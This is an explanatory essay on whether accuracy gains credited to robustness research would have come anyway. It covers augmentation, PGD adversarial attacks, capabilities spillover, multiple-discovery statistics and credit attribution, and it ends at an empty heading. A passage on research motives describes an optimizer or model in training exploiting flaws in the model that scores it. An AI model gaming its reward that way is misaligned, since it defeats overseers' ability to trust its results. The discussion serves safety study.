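# Would capability gains credited to robustness research have happened anyway?

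## Robustness research, generalization research and the disputed gains

A machine learning model is a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following hand-written rules. Generalization is how well the model performs on new data from the same source as its training data, and robustness is how well it keeps that performance on corrupted, unusual or hostile inputs. Many people count robustness research as part of AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from doing harm. Some training techniques associated with robustness research also make models more accurate on ordinary data, which has started an argument over whether safety researchers sped up the technology they wanted to make safe. They sped it up very little if mainstream researchers already had those techniques or were about to find them.

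### Training, overfitting and augmentation

An image classifier takes in the pixel values of a picture and puts out a probability for each possible label. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights, to lower the *training loss*, a measure of how badly the model does on the labelled examples it learns from. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. A probability of 0.9 costs about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 costs about 4.6. With weights $\theta$ and $n$ labelled images $(x_i, y_i)$, training looks for the $\theta$ that minimizes

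$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big).$$

A low training loss is little evidence that a model will do well on new data, because a large network can memorize its training data. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) randomly relabelled every training image in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and trained a network of about 1.6 million weights on them. It reached 100% accuracy on the training images and 9.78% on new ones, about what guessing would give. Researchers therefore hold back *test data*, labelled images that the model never sees in training. A model that does much better on its training data than on test data has *overfitted*.

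The same network, a small version of a design called Inception, gave these results with the true labels:

| Random crops | Weight decay | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 100% | 85.75% |
| no | yes | 100% | 86.03% |
| yes | no | 100% | 89.31% |
| yes | yes | 100% | 89.05% |

The four runs are indistinguishable by training accuracy, but they differ by up to 3.56 points on the test images. Weight decay and random crops are both forms of *regularization*, or measures against overfitting. Weight decay adds a penalty $\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ to the loss, which pushes the weights towards zero and so, according to the overview *Generalization Error in Deep Learning* (2018), confines training to a simpler set of possible solutions. Random cropping is a form of *augmentation*, which means training on altered copies of the data. On each pass the network gets a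 slightly different cut-out of every photograph, with the label unchanged. In these runs, the crops alone removed a quarter of the test errors. Weight decay did very little, and the small drop when it was added to the crops may be noise.

Zhang and colleagues concluded that regularization often helps but is neither necessary nor sufficient for good generalization. For example, AlexNet, an older design, reached 81.22% accuracy with both crops and weight decay, well below Inception's accuracy with neither. So whenever an augmentation improves accuracy, a better architecture or another augmentation might have improved it as much.

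Generalization research and robustness research both use augmentation. A programmer may add random noise to training images to improve accuracy on clean test images or to make a model work better with a bad camera, and the code is the same in both cases.

### Corruptions, odd photographs and attacks

The bad camera is an example of random corruption. Noise, blur or compression degrades the picture, but nobody chose the damage to cause a mistake. Researchers can test a classifier simply by corrupting the test images and measuring its accuracy again. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) standardized this procedure with ImageNet-C, a corrupted version of the test images from ImageNet, the large photograph collection that researchers have long used to compare image classifiers.

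Other inputs are undamaged but strange, such as an object in an unexpected setting or at an odd angle. Researchers test for this kind of robustness with collections of real photographs that existing classifiers often misclassify. ImageNet-A, for example, contains photographs selected because a standard network got them wrong.

An adversary goes further and searches for the input that does the most harm. An *adversarial perturbation* of an image is the small change $\delta$ that solves

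$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \varepsilon} \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big),$$

where $\varepsilon$ caps the size of the change. The standard way to look for it is projected gradient descent, or PGD. The attacker computes which direction of pixel change raises the loss fastest, takes a small step that way, trims the total change back to the cap, and repeats. A usual cap is 8/255, meaning that no colour value may move by more than 8 steps on a scale of 255. *Adversarial training* feeds such images back into training with their correct labels, so that the model minimizes its loss on the worst inputs the attack can find.

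Adversarial robustness is harder to measure than the other kinds because the score depends on how good the attack is. The aim is to measure the loss under the worst allowed change, and an attack that misses that change makes the model look safer than it is. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) built new attacks for defences suspected of merely hiding their weak spots from the usual attack, and measured much lower accuracy.

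A model can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2021) reports that no method consistently improved robustness across its many experiments on corrupted and unusual images. The tests also differ in how they relate to *clean accuracy*, which is accuracy on unmodified test data. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) compared how vision models rank on ImageNet accuracy and on robustness. The correlation was 97.9% for ImageNet-A, but −41.8% for PGD attacks among 63 adversarially trained models. These figures compare finished models, so they do not measure the effect of any one technique. They are still a good reason to distrust any claim that robustness raises or lowers accuracy if it does not name the kind of robustness.

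### Why people did the work

Researchers have worked on these problems for several reasons, and people arguing about spillover tend to conflate them. The simplest reason is to raise average accuracy, which is the usual motive for generalization research.

Much robustness research aims instead to make deployed systems reliable or secure. Hendrycks and Dietterich offered their benchmark as a way to see which classifiers are preferable in safety-critical applications. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) argues that anyone who studies a set of attack rules in the name of security should describe at least one realistic situation in which an attacker would follow them. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) lists defence against real attackers and worst-case reliability as common reasons to study the subject. It also gives a scientific reason. Small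 changes that would not trouble a person can reduce a very accurate classifier to guessing, so robustness measures a part of the gap between machine and human abilities that accuracy misses.

The remaining motive concerns advanced AI. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) argue that developers may one day train one model to score outcomes by how well they fit human values, and set a second system to get the highest score it can. The scoring model would be a neural network with weak spots like any other, so a strong optimizer may find bad inputs that score well, much as PGD finds an image that fools a classifier. Making the scoring model more resistant to such inputs would make it harder to game, until doing the task properly became easier. The research organization FAR.AI made a related argument in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*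 (2023). Safety researchers had often assumed that capable systems would become robust on their own, but even superhuman game-playing programs turned out to have exploitable weaknesses, so worst-case performance may keep lagging behind average performance.

A single document can give both the security motive and the advanced-AI motive. FAR.AI's *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (2024) mentions algorithmic trading and intrusion detection alongside the danger that a model in training will exploit flaws in the model that grades it. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) lists attacks by people and by other AI systems as threats that robustness work could guard against. The two motives probably overlap more now that the deployed systems are the advanced ones. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still includes adversarial robustness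 among its priorities. It cites a competition that produced over 60,000 exploits against the safeguards of 19 AI systems in production, and it calls adversarial training "a standard but flawed defense". The disputed accuracy gains, however, come mostly from an earlier period, when researchers typically studied photograph classifiers.

There is decent evidence that much robustness research was motivated by making current systems reliable, not by concern about advanced AI. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 safety papers, mostly peer-reviewed, from searches that ended in November 2023. It found a large body of work on practical problems of current systems, and the largest group of papers dealt with noise and outliers. The review cannot give exact shares, because "robust" was one of its search terms and it excluded the online forums where concern about advanced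 AI is most common. But *Arguments for robustness in AI alignment*, a post on one of those forums, LessWrong, also says that most popular robustness papers address short-term failures, such as those in autonomous driving, even though the post defends robustness as critical in the long term.

Stated motives are imperfect evidence. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* is a 2021 academic paper by Hendrycks and three others. According to a later post that Hendrycks co-wrote for the series *Pragmatic AI Safety*, much of the paper's audience would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk, so the authors saved that discussion for elsewhere. Some introductions that mention only self-driving cars may therefore omit some of their authors' motives, though it is unclear how many do.

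### Capabilities spillover

*Capabilities spillover* is an increase in general capability from research presented as safety or robustness work. Hendrycks and Mazeika call it a "capabilities externality". Their examples of general capabilities include accuracy on typical tasks and reasoning on typical problems, and they suggest ImageNet accuracy as an indicator for image models.

People who want safety research to avoid advancing capability argue that capability's net effect on safety is unclear. A more intelligent system makes fewer blunders, but it can do more damage if people misuse it or it pursues the wrong goal. They argue that, because many others already work on capability, a safety researcher adds more by improving the balance between safety and capability than by advancing both. Some also worry that faster progress brings dangerous systems sooner and leaves less time to prepare.

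The disputed claim is that robustness research produced techniques that raised clean accuracy in mainstream machine learning. Commenters on a LessWrong post, *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*, debated a version of it. One named robustness as a salient example of safety work that improves capabilities, and thought it would be a mistake to avoid such work for that reason. Another replied that most adversarial robustness research doesn't improve capabilities. The first then argued that unreliability keeps machine learning out of many applications, so any robustness work that succeeds in practice makes products more valuable. That is surely right about products, but commercial value is much broader than clean accuracy, so the two commenters were partly talking about different things.

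According to the post by Hendrycks, nearly all methods for adversarial robustness in vision fail to raise clean accuracy, and adversarial training lowers it dramatically. The post's one exception is in language models, where adversarial examples written by people do seem to improve general capabilities.

"Nearly all" still allows for exceptions. *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, a talk by Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, puts the number of papers on adversarial examples at about 10,000. If one in a hundred contained something useful for ordinary accuracy, that would be a hundred papers. The denial also does not cover robustness research on noise, masking and blended images. So the claim, if true, is true of particular techniques, and averages over the whole field cannot show whether it is true. Two candidates are AugMix, which mixes several altered versions of an image, and AdvProp, which uses adversarial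 images as extra training data.

### A question of history and a question of definition

Even when a technique plainly raises accuracy, two questions remain. The first is the size of the *counterfactual gain*, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without a given paper, research line or motive. The random crops above, for example, added 3.56 points. Suppose, contrary to fact, that crops had first come from a robustness laboratory, and that a *substitute*, another technique available in the same year, added 3 points to the same network. Without the laboratory, the field would have been about half a point worse off, and only until somebody else thought of cropping. The counterfactual gain depends on dates and on what other groups were doing, neither of which changes the measured effect of 3.56 points.

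It is also unsettled what makes a gain count as spillover. It could be the researchers' motive, the technique's effect, or the type of problem they were working on. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, defines safety as avoiding unintended harm and robustness as staying reliable under bad conditions, and treats robustness as often necessary for safety but not sufficient. Under definitions like these, a paper can be robustness research without obviously being safety research, so people may disagree about whether its side effects count as spillover from safety research.

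The question of when the field would otherwise have found a method is separate from the question of whether its gains count as spillover from robustness research. Suppose a researcher who works on robustness out of fear of advanced AI publishes a method that adds two points of clean accuracy, a month after an image-recognition team posted the same method. The counterfactual gain is close to zero, but a definition based on motive would still count it as spillover. If an engineer who wants cameras to work in the rain, and has never thought about advanced AI, finds a trick that nobody else would have found for five years, the counterfactual gain is large. A definition based on motive may exclude that gain, while one based on effect may include it.

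## How to estimate what would have happened otherwise

### Removing a paper, a research line or a motive

Estimating a counterfactual gain starts with deciding what to remove from history. Someone who asks whether a laboratory should have withheld a technique is imagining history without one paper. The question of whether robustness research sped up machine learning requires removing the whole research line, including other robustness laboratories that might have found the technique a few months later. One can also keep all the researchers and remove only their interest in robustness.

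The estimated delay can depend heavily on whether we imagine the field without one paper or without any robustness research. Suppose a robustness laboratory publishes a new augmentation that other robustness laboratories would otherwise have found at a combined rate of 1.5 times a year, and image-recognition teams with no interest in robustness at a rate of 0.5 times a year. If these discoveries happen at random and at a steady rate, the average wait for the next one, in years, is one divided by the yearly rate. Without the paper, the combined rate is 2 a year, so the average wait is six months. Without any robustness research, only the image-recognition teams could find the idea, and the average wait is two years.

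Without the robustness motive, the wait depends on what the researchers would have done instead. If a third of the work at the other robustness laboratories would have gone ahead anyway, because researchers also expected it to improve clean accuracy, those laboratories would still contribute 0.5 finds a year. The total rate would then be one find a year, and the average wait would be one year. The wait also depends on which motive is removed. Removing only concern about advanced AI would leave in place the large body of work on making current systems reliable.

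If the whole line of research is removed, its researchers would have worked on something else. Some would have moved into generalization research and found things there, so two years may be too long an estimate of the delay. On the other hand, a research line also supplies questions. Simonton (2004), in *Creativity in Science*, retells an informal experiment by the psychologist Herbert Simon. Simon told eight applied mathematicians about data that fitted an exponential curve at large values and a straight line at small ones, and asked for one smooth function that would fit both. Five of them found one within minutes. It was the formula for black-body radiation, which had earned Max Planck a Nobel Prize. The mathematicians did not have to collect the data or notice that a formula was missing. An image-recognition team might likewise have been able to invent a robustness technique easily if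 asked, but gone years without it because nobody on the team had a reason to look.

### From a measured gain to a delay

A paper on a new technique usually reports the gain over a baseline, the same network trained without the technique. Suppose, in the same invented example, that the baseline has a clean accuracy of 76.0%, the new augmentation raises it to 77.0%, and the best substitute then available reaches 76.8%. The paper would report a gain of 1.0 point, but without the augmentation, accuracy would have been only 0.2 points lower until somebody else had the idea.

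At 2 finds a year the expected delay is half a year, and the expected loss is

$$0.2 \text{ points} \times 0.5 \text{ years} = 0.1 \text{ point-years},$$

where a point-year is one percentage point of accuracy missing for one year. Someone who credited the paper with a permanent gain of 1.0 point would count 10 point-years over a decade, a hundred times as much.

The comparison with a substitute needs care when the two techniques can work together. If both at once reached 77.5%, the loss from never having the new one would be 0.7 points, because people would otherwise have had the substitute alone. The substitute also has to exist in time. Suppose it came out three months after the new augmentation. Until then the field would have lacked the full 1.0 point, unless somebody rediscovered the augmentation first. The chance that nobody has done so after $t$ years is $e^{-2t}$, so the expected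 loss is

$$\int_0^{0.25} 1.0\,e^{-2t}\,dt + \int_{0.25}^{\infty} 0.2\,e^{-2t}\,dt \approx 0.20 + 0.06 = 0.26 \text{ point-years}.$$

Three months' difference in the date of a rival technique has more than doubled the answer.

The substitute may itself be a product of robustness research. In that case it stays when one paper goes, but it disappears along with the research line. The invented numbers then give:

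| What is missing from history | Accuracy gap | Average wait | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The paper | 0.2 points | 0.5 years | 0.1 point-years |
| The robustness motive | 0.2 points | 1 year | 0.2 point-years |
| The research line, but not the substitute | 0.2 points | 2 years | 0.4 point-years |
| The research line and the substitute | 1.0 point | 2 years | 2.0 point-years |

The same measured gain of 1.0 point therefore supports estimates that differ by a factor of twenty. The claim that robustness research sped up mainstream machine learning is about the research line, so it belongs in the last two rows. A close rival to a particular paper does not refute that claim if the rival also came from robustness research.

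The rediscovery rate is the hardest of these numbers to find. Suppose it is equally likely to be 2 a year or 0.1 a year. The expected wait is then the average of half a year and ten years, or 5.25 years. Averaging the two rates first would wrongly give a wait of less than a year. Even a modest chance that nobody else was looking can account for most of the estimate. But techniques go out of use. If the field abandons this kind of network after five years, a gap of 0.2 points adds up to at most 1 point-year, however slow rediscovery would have been.

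### How often somebody else makes the same discovery

In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed nearly 150 cases of multiple discovery, including calculus, natural selection and the telephone. Robert Merton, a sociologist of science, had collected more than 260 by 1961. He went further and proposed, in a passage that the blog post *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes, that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", including those that seem to have had a single discoverer. On that view, discoveries made by only one person are the ones that need explaining.

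A list of multiple discoveries shows that they happen but not how often, because it omits discoveries that only one person made and ideas that everybody missed. Such a list therefore can't establish Merton's view of science in general, which would mean that almost no paper makes a lasting difference. Merton recognized part of this problem in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), where he wrote that a discovery is inevitable only under "still poorly identified" conditions, and that we usually do not know how many people worked on the same problem and failed.

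The Poisson distribution offers a way to reason about the missing cases. It describes the number of successes when many people each have a small, independent chance of succeeding. If the expected number of other discoverers is $m$, the probability of exactly $k$ of them is

$$P(k) = \frac{e^{-m} m^k}{k!}.$$

Setting $k = 0$ gives $e^{-m}$, the chance that nobody else makes the discovery. The chance that somebody does is $1 - e^{-m}$, which is about 63% for $m = 1$ and 95% for $m = 3$. At the invented rate of 2 finds a year, $m$ grows to 1 after six months and 3 after eighteen.

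The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton applied this model to historical lists. A list of multiples omits discoveries made once or never, but one can still estimate $m$ from it, because in a Poisson distribution the ratio of triple to double discoveries is $m/3$. Simonton's 1979 collection of 579 multiples had 449 doubles and 104 triples, which gives an $m$ of about 0.7. A fit to the whole collection gives about 0.8. If $m$ is 0.8, people would miss 45% of the discoveries open to them, make 36% once, and make 19% more than once.

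So the model can reproduce a long list of multiples without making any discovery inevitable. It implies that only about a third of the discoveries people made had a second discoverer. (A discoverer picked at random is more likely to have shared the discovery, about 55%, because every double discovery contributes two people to pick from.) These figures depend heavily on an assumption, since the model infers the missed and single discoveries from the multiples alone. The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because people stop looking when they hear that someone has succeeded. In 1983, the sociologists Augustine Brannigan and Richard Wanner proposed a model in which each discovery lowers the chance of another, and Simonton (1986) examined it in *Multiples, Poisson distributions, and chance*.

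Later researchers tried to count duplicates across a whole population of work. The economist Matt Clancy reviewed several of these counts in *How common is independent discovery?* In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 63% said somebody had beaten them to a result at least once in their careers, but only 1.2% said this had already happened to their current project. Assuming that projects were on average half finished, Clancy put the risk for a whole project at about 2.5%. A study of evolutionary medicine looked at technical terms new to the field that later papers adopted. In 5.6% of cases, more than one paper introduced the term in the same year, but this figure is probably too high because some of those papers shared an author. Until 2013, the US patent office held proceedings when two applicants claimed the same invention. Even if every such case was a true duplicate, they made up only about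 0.02% of granted applications.

Clancy then used the risk of duplication to estimate the chance of later rediscovery. If an abandoned idea has a 2–3% chance of being rediscovered each year, the chance that nobody publishes it within twenty years is 54–67%. With a 10% yearly chance, it is 12%. For the invented augmentation, a 10% yearly chance would mean a delay of about ten years and a loss of 2 point-years, compared with 0.1 at 2 finds a year. A 2.5% chance would mean about forty years and 8 point-years, if the technique stayed useful that long. The loss therefore depends heavily on whether a technique resembles an average paper or an idea that many groups were chasing.

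Important ideas seem to attract more discoverers. In structural biology, where researchers work out the shapes of proteins, Clancy reports that papers on multiply discovered proteins received 26 citations in five years, against 17 for the others. Hill and Stein give a reason in *Race to the Bottom*. In their model of the same field, the projects with the highest scientific potential draw the most competitors. In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, the engineer Brian Potter examines about 190 historically important inventions from 1800 to 1970. He found more than one workable description or serious attempt for 105 of them, and more than one success or near-success for 72. Those 72 are nearly 40% of the sample, many times the rate for ordinary papers.

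For accuracy gains, the importance that matters is the importance people could see in advance. Clancy suspects that discoveries are fragile when their importance is unexpected, because few people work on them. Potter's sample is weak evidence against this, since it has a high rate of multiples even though it includes inventions whose value people recognized only later. The distinction is still useful here. Many groups were competing to raise ImageNet accuracy, so an obvious way to raise it probably had several potential discoverers, more than a technique that most people expected to lower accuracy.

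None of these rates transfers directly to machine learning. Determining a protein structure can take years, whereas a team can often test a new augmentation on a small image dataset in days, and many people can run the test. The rediscovery rate for augmentations is therefore probably well above 10% a year, but we can't tell how far above from counts in biology and patents.

### Why counts of duplicates mislead

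Published papers leave out some of the people who would have made a discovery, because a team that learns it has lost a race may abandon the project or turn it into something else. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found a way to identify such teams using the Protein Data Bank. Structural biologists must deposit their results there before journals will publish them, and the deposits stay hidden from rivals until publication, usually two to six months later. The records contain 1,611 races in which separate teams deposited the same structure before either could see the other's. These races involve about 5% of all projects.

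Of the teams that lost at this late stage, 85% still published. Teams that lost earlier, after collecting data but before depositing a result, took 1.4 years longer to finish than those that lost after depositing. They tended to add more structures and analysis of what the protein does. A historian reading only the published papers might not recognize such a paper as a duplicate. Machine learning teams presumably do the same when they see their own idea in someone else's preprint, adding a new task or a theoretical explanation. Counts of published duplicates therefore overstate how long somebody else would have taken to have the idea.

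Asking researchers how close they were is an unreliable way to correct for this, because they misjudge the risk of losing a race. Hill and Stein surveyed 822 structural biologists, who estimated the chance of this happening between submission and publication at 27%, but the rate in the records was 3%. This weakens an argument that the historian John Hedley Brooke attributes to Merton, who took scientists' concern for priority as evidence that others would have made the same discoveries if they had not been beaten to them. Recollections that "everyone was about to do it" deserve similar caution unless code or a draft supports them.

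The opposite bias comes from ideas that nobody had. A historian can list the techniques that people found twice, but not those that everyone missed while they were within reach. Some late discoveries suggest what this second group might contain. Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026) gives randomized clinical trials and experimental economics as examples of ideas that could have come much earlier. Potter has since used an AI model, Claude, to estimate when a wide range of inventions first became possible. In an extract on the blog (Roughly) Daily, 107 of 166 inventions arrived within 50 years of their earliest plausible date, so more than a third took longer. Marginal Revolution interprets the results as evidence that most inventions could not have come much earlier. That may be fair on the scale of centuries, but fifty years is several times as long as the whole recent history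 of deep learning, so an augmentation that arrived three years late would count as on time.

Discoveries that seem independent can also have a common source. Charles Goodyear and Thomas Hancock both developed ways to vulcanize rubber, but according to *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, Hancock apparently started only after obtaining a sample of Goodyear's rubber. The influence is often less direct, as when two teams read the same earlier paper and take the same next step. If that paper was about robustness, either team would probably have found the idea without the other, but both might have missed it without robustness research.

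Wars have provided rough tests of how much scientists depend on reading each other. Clancy describes a study of the First World War, when journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late and the share of citations to the other side's papers fell by 85%. The titles of the two sides' papers became less alike each year until the war ended, as scientists drifted towards different subjects instead of finding the same things in parallel. In a similar story from the Cold War, the American mathematician Persi Diaconis had an unsolved problem for 20 years before he asked a Soviet colleague for help and learned that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems. Subject matter and funding also differed between the two sides, so these cases do not isolate the effect of reading. But they make it risky to treat two teams in one closely connected field as independent draws from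 a Poisson distribution.

### Credit when two teams find the same thing

So far the estimate has used a "but for" test, which credits a paper with whatever would not have happened without it. Suppose teams A and B independently post the same technique in the same week, and it adds 1.0 point. If either paper had not existed, the field would still have had the other, so the test gives neither team any credit, even though the whole point came from their work. Philosophers call this overdetermination. In a related case, which they call preemption, A publishes first, and B, which would have finished six months later, reads the paper and stops. The test then credits A only with the six-month head start.

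In 1973 the philosopher David Lewis analysed causation in terms of what would have happened otherwise. In cases of preemption, he counted A as a cause because a chain of dependence connects A's work to the outcome. Once B has stopped, the field's use of the technique depends on A's paper being available, and the paper depends on A's work. No such chain leads from B's abandoned project. This reasoning doesn't resolve an exact tie, where Lewis thought that common sense gives no firm verdict.

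Joseph Halpern, a computer scientist, and Judea Pearl, known for mathematical work on causation, treated both cases with equations. Let $A$ and $B$ equal 1 if the respective team publishes, and let the gain $G$ occur if either does:

$$G = A \text{ or } B.$$

Their 2005 definition lets us test whether the gain depends on A's paper under a changed circumstance, subject to some restrictions. If we set $B$ to 0, the gain depends on A's paper, so that paper is an actual cause. By the same test, B's paper is a cause too. Halpern's later revision lets us hold other facts fixed only at their actual values. In a tie, neither paper alone then causes the gain, but the two together do, and each is part of the cause. In the preemption case, we can hold fixed the fact that B published nothing. The gain then depends on A's paper, which alone is the cause.

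With these definitions, we can identify which teams count as causes, but we still need a way to divide the 1.0 point between them. In 1953, the economist Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide what players in a game produce jointly. Each player's share is the average of what they add when they join, taken over every possible order of joining. In the tie, whichever team joins first adds 1.0 point and the other adds nothing, so each gets 0.5.

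The method also handles unequal teams. Suppose that A's version adds 1.0 point, B's adds 0.8, and using both is no better than using A's. Writing $v$ for the gain available from a set of teams, A's share is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,v(A) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big[v(A,B) - v(B)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}(1.0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.2) = 0.6,$$

and B's share is 0.4. The but-for test would give A 0.2 and B nothing. Shapley shares always add up to the total, which makes them attractive for dividing praise or blame.

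Shapley values are less useful for judging what difference a research line made, because they depend on who counts as a player. Suppose nine robustness laboratories and one image-recognition team all publish the same technique on the same day. Robustness research gets 90% of the credit if each group counts as a player, but 50% if each field does. Yet removing all robustness research would not have delayed the technique, because the image-recognition team would still have published it that day.

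The but-for difference is the right number for a decision about research, provided that one removes everything the decision would have removed. Either A or B could truthfully say that its own paper made no difference, but a funder choosing whether to pay for both projects could not, because without either paper the field would have lacked the full one-point gain. Adding the two zeros misleads the funder because each describes a world without one of the papers, and the funder's decision depends on a world without either. Lewis's account and Halpern and Pearl's are better suited to a historical statement such as "this technique came from robustness research", which can be true even when the counterfactual gain was zero.

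### The evidence that historical cases need

A history of one of these techniques needs, above all, the dates when ideas became public. In machine learning, that is often the day of the first preprint, months before the conference. If two papers appeared within a week of each other, almost certainly neither copied the other. If they appeared a year apart, the later team may have borrowed the idea, so its paper is weak evidence that the field would have found the technique anyway. Submission records also help. ICLR, a large machine learning conference, keeps many rejected papers public, and these can include work by teams that were beaten to an idea.

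Citations are some evidence of influence. They matter especially for clusters of similar techniques, such as those of 2017 and 2020, because the authors may all have been reading the same work. A shared citation to a robustness paper does not prove that the idea came from there, and researchers do not cite everything that influences them. But if an image-recognition paper cites only earlier work on overfitting, its technique is more likely to have been developed independently of robustness research.

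Citations also show which version of a technique people took up. Merton discussed the argument that when several people make the same discovery, all but one of them are superfluous. He called it "logically air-tight and sociologically false", because it assumes that a discovery enters science as soon as somebody makes it. Many discoveries go unnoticed until someone makes them again. The delay that matters is the time until people start using a technique, so a robustness paper could have hastened a gain even if an obscure generalization paper had described the technique first.

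Precursors need the same scrutiny. Bell Labs applied to patent the transistor in 1948, but the physicist Julius Lilienfeld had filed a patent for a similar idea in 1926. *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* points out that Lilienfeld almost certainly could not have built a working device with the materials of the time. Similarly, an early paper that adds noise to the inputs of a tiny network shows that the idea was available, but not that anyone would have made it work on ImageNet.

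The authors' stated motives can help us estimate what would have happened without the robustness motive, but they are very little help in estimating how soon another team would have found the technique. They are most informative when the paper also describes the experiments that led to the technique. If the authors were trying to raise clean accuracy and tested robustness afterwards, the technique probably did not depend on an interest in robustness, even if the paper's title emphasizes it.

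The best evidence about substitutes comes from an experiment that trains the same network on the same data with each technique, tunes each equally, and then tests them together. Comparing the best published scores gives much weaker evidence because the networks and training times usually differ. When a paper compares its technique only with plain training, the reported gain is usually best read as an upper limit on what the field would have lacked without the technique.

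## Noise and random transformations, which predate modern robustness research

The current wave of research on adversarial images began around 2013. By then, people had been training neural networks on noisy and distorted data for more than twenty years, mostly because they had too little data and wanted the networks to generalize better.

### Distorted digits and noisy inputs

Handwritten digit recognition was an early use of random transformations. A slightly tilted 3 is still a 3, but a network that has seen only a few hundred digits may not have learned this. In 1990 Henry Baird trained character recognizers on artificially distorted copies of the characters, an early form of data augmentation.

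The next year Simard, Victorri and colleagues, in *Tangent Prop*, credited Baird with this method and proposed a faster one. They rotated an image by a tiny angle, subtracted the original and divided by the angle. The result is a *tangent vector* $v$, which describes how each pixel starts to change as the image turns. For a network output $y$, training then adds the penalty

$$\mu\,(\nabla_x y \cdot v)^2,$$

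where $\nabla_x y$ is the gradient of the output with respect to the pixels and $\mu$ sets the strength. The penalty is zero if a small rotation leaves the output unchanged, so the network can learn to ignore rotations without seeing a rotated digit. Shifts and changes of scale each get their own tangent vector.

Simard and colleagues wanted to shorten training, use less data and let the programmer choose what the network should ignore. In one experiment, a small network learned a curve with three flat stretches in 8,000 passes through the data with distorted copies and 1,300 with tangent vectors. Each pass with tangent vectors also took less computation, so training was about ten times faster overall. According to the patent on the method, *Training System for Neural Networks*, the US Postal Service paid for the work, and tests on handwritten zip codes were under way in 1991.

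These distortions imitated the ordinary variety of people's handwriting, which was already present in the test data, so their purpose was generalization, although one could also call insensitivity to rotation a kind of robustness. The random crops that removed a quarter of the test errors in Zhang and colleagues' experiment came from the same idea.

Random noise has a similar history. In 1991 Jocelyn Sietsma and Robert Dow reported in *Creating artificial neural networks that generalize* that adding noise to a network's inputs during training could improve its performance on new data. Reed and Marks (1999), in *Effects of Training with Noisy Inputs*, explained that adding fresh noise on every pass blurs the data, because the network never sees exactly the same input twice. They cited nine studies that had found better generalization and fault tolerance, which is the ability to keep working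 when something breaks. So researchers knew early on that noise had both benefits, and either was reason enough to use it.

### What noise does to the loss

Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, explained why training with noise helps. Tikhonov regularization is an older mathematical method that penalizes a function for changing too sharply. Bishop wanted to control a network's complexity so that it would fit the pattern in the data without memorizing the noise, and did not discuss corrupted test images or attackers.

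Take a network with a single output $y(x)$, a target $t$ and the squared error $(y(x)-t)^2$. Add to the inputs a random vector $\xi$ whose components are independent, with mean zero and variance $s^2$. If the noise is small, the output is approximately

$$y(x+\xi) \approx y(x) + \sum_i \xi_i \frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} \xi_i \xi_j \frac{\partial^2 y}{\partial x_i \partial x_j}.$$

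Now put this into the squared error and average over the noise. Each $\xi_i$ averages to zero and each $\xi_i^2$ to $s^2$. Leaving out smaller terms gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y(x+\xi)-t)^2\big] \approx (y-t)^2 + s^2\lVert\nabla_x y\rVert^2 + s^2 (y-t)\sum_i \frac{\partial^2 y}{\partial x_i^2}.$$

The middle term penalizes steepness. The last term depends on curvature and is awkward because it can be negative. Bishop showed that it hardly matters near the optimum. Squared error is lowest when the output equals the average target for that input, and small noise moves the best output away from this average by only about $s^2$. Averaged over the targets, $y-t$ is therefore on the order of $s^2$, so the curvature term is on the order of $s^4$. This leaves the ordinary error plus $s^2$ times the squared gradient. The argument assumes small noise, plenty of data and a network flexible enough to come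 close to the average target.

For a linear model $y = 3x_1 + 4x_2$, the gradient is $(3, 4)$ and its squared length is 25, so noise with $s = 0.1$ adds a penalty of $0.01 \times 25 = 0.25$ to the expected squared error. (Bishop halved both the error and the penalty, which would make the penalty 0.125 and leave the best weights the same.) A linear model has no curvature, so the formula is exact for noise of any size. The penalty is also identical to weight decay with $\lambda = s^2$, so weight decay already gives a linear model any benefit that this kind of noise would.

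Nonlinear networks also had alternatives to noise. In *Regularization and Complexity Control in Feed-forward Networks* (1995), Bishop compared noise with choosing a different architecture, stopping training early and adding a penalty directly. He found the four methods closely similar and recommended the direct penalty for most practical purposes. Other researchers were also working on the mathematics of training with noise. Bishop credited A. R. Webb with deriving the formula in 1993, including the curvature term, and mentioned a similar 1992 analysis by K. Matsuoka that contained an error.

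Adding noise is not fully equivalent to regularization. *The Effects of Adding Noise During Backpropagation Training on a Generalization Performance* confirms that input noise favours smooth functions, but describes the resulting penalty terms as related to those of standard regularization, not the same. It also reports that weak noise on a network's outputs adds only a constant to the objective and so cannot improve generalization. The benefit of noise comes from its effect on the slope of the function, not from randomness alone.

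### The same penalties from worst-case reasoning

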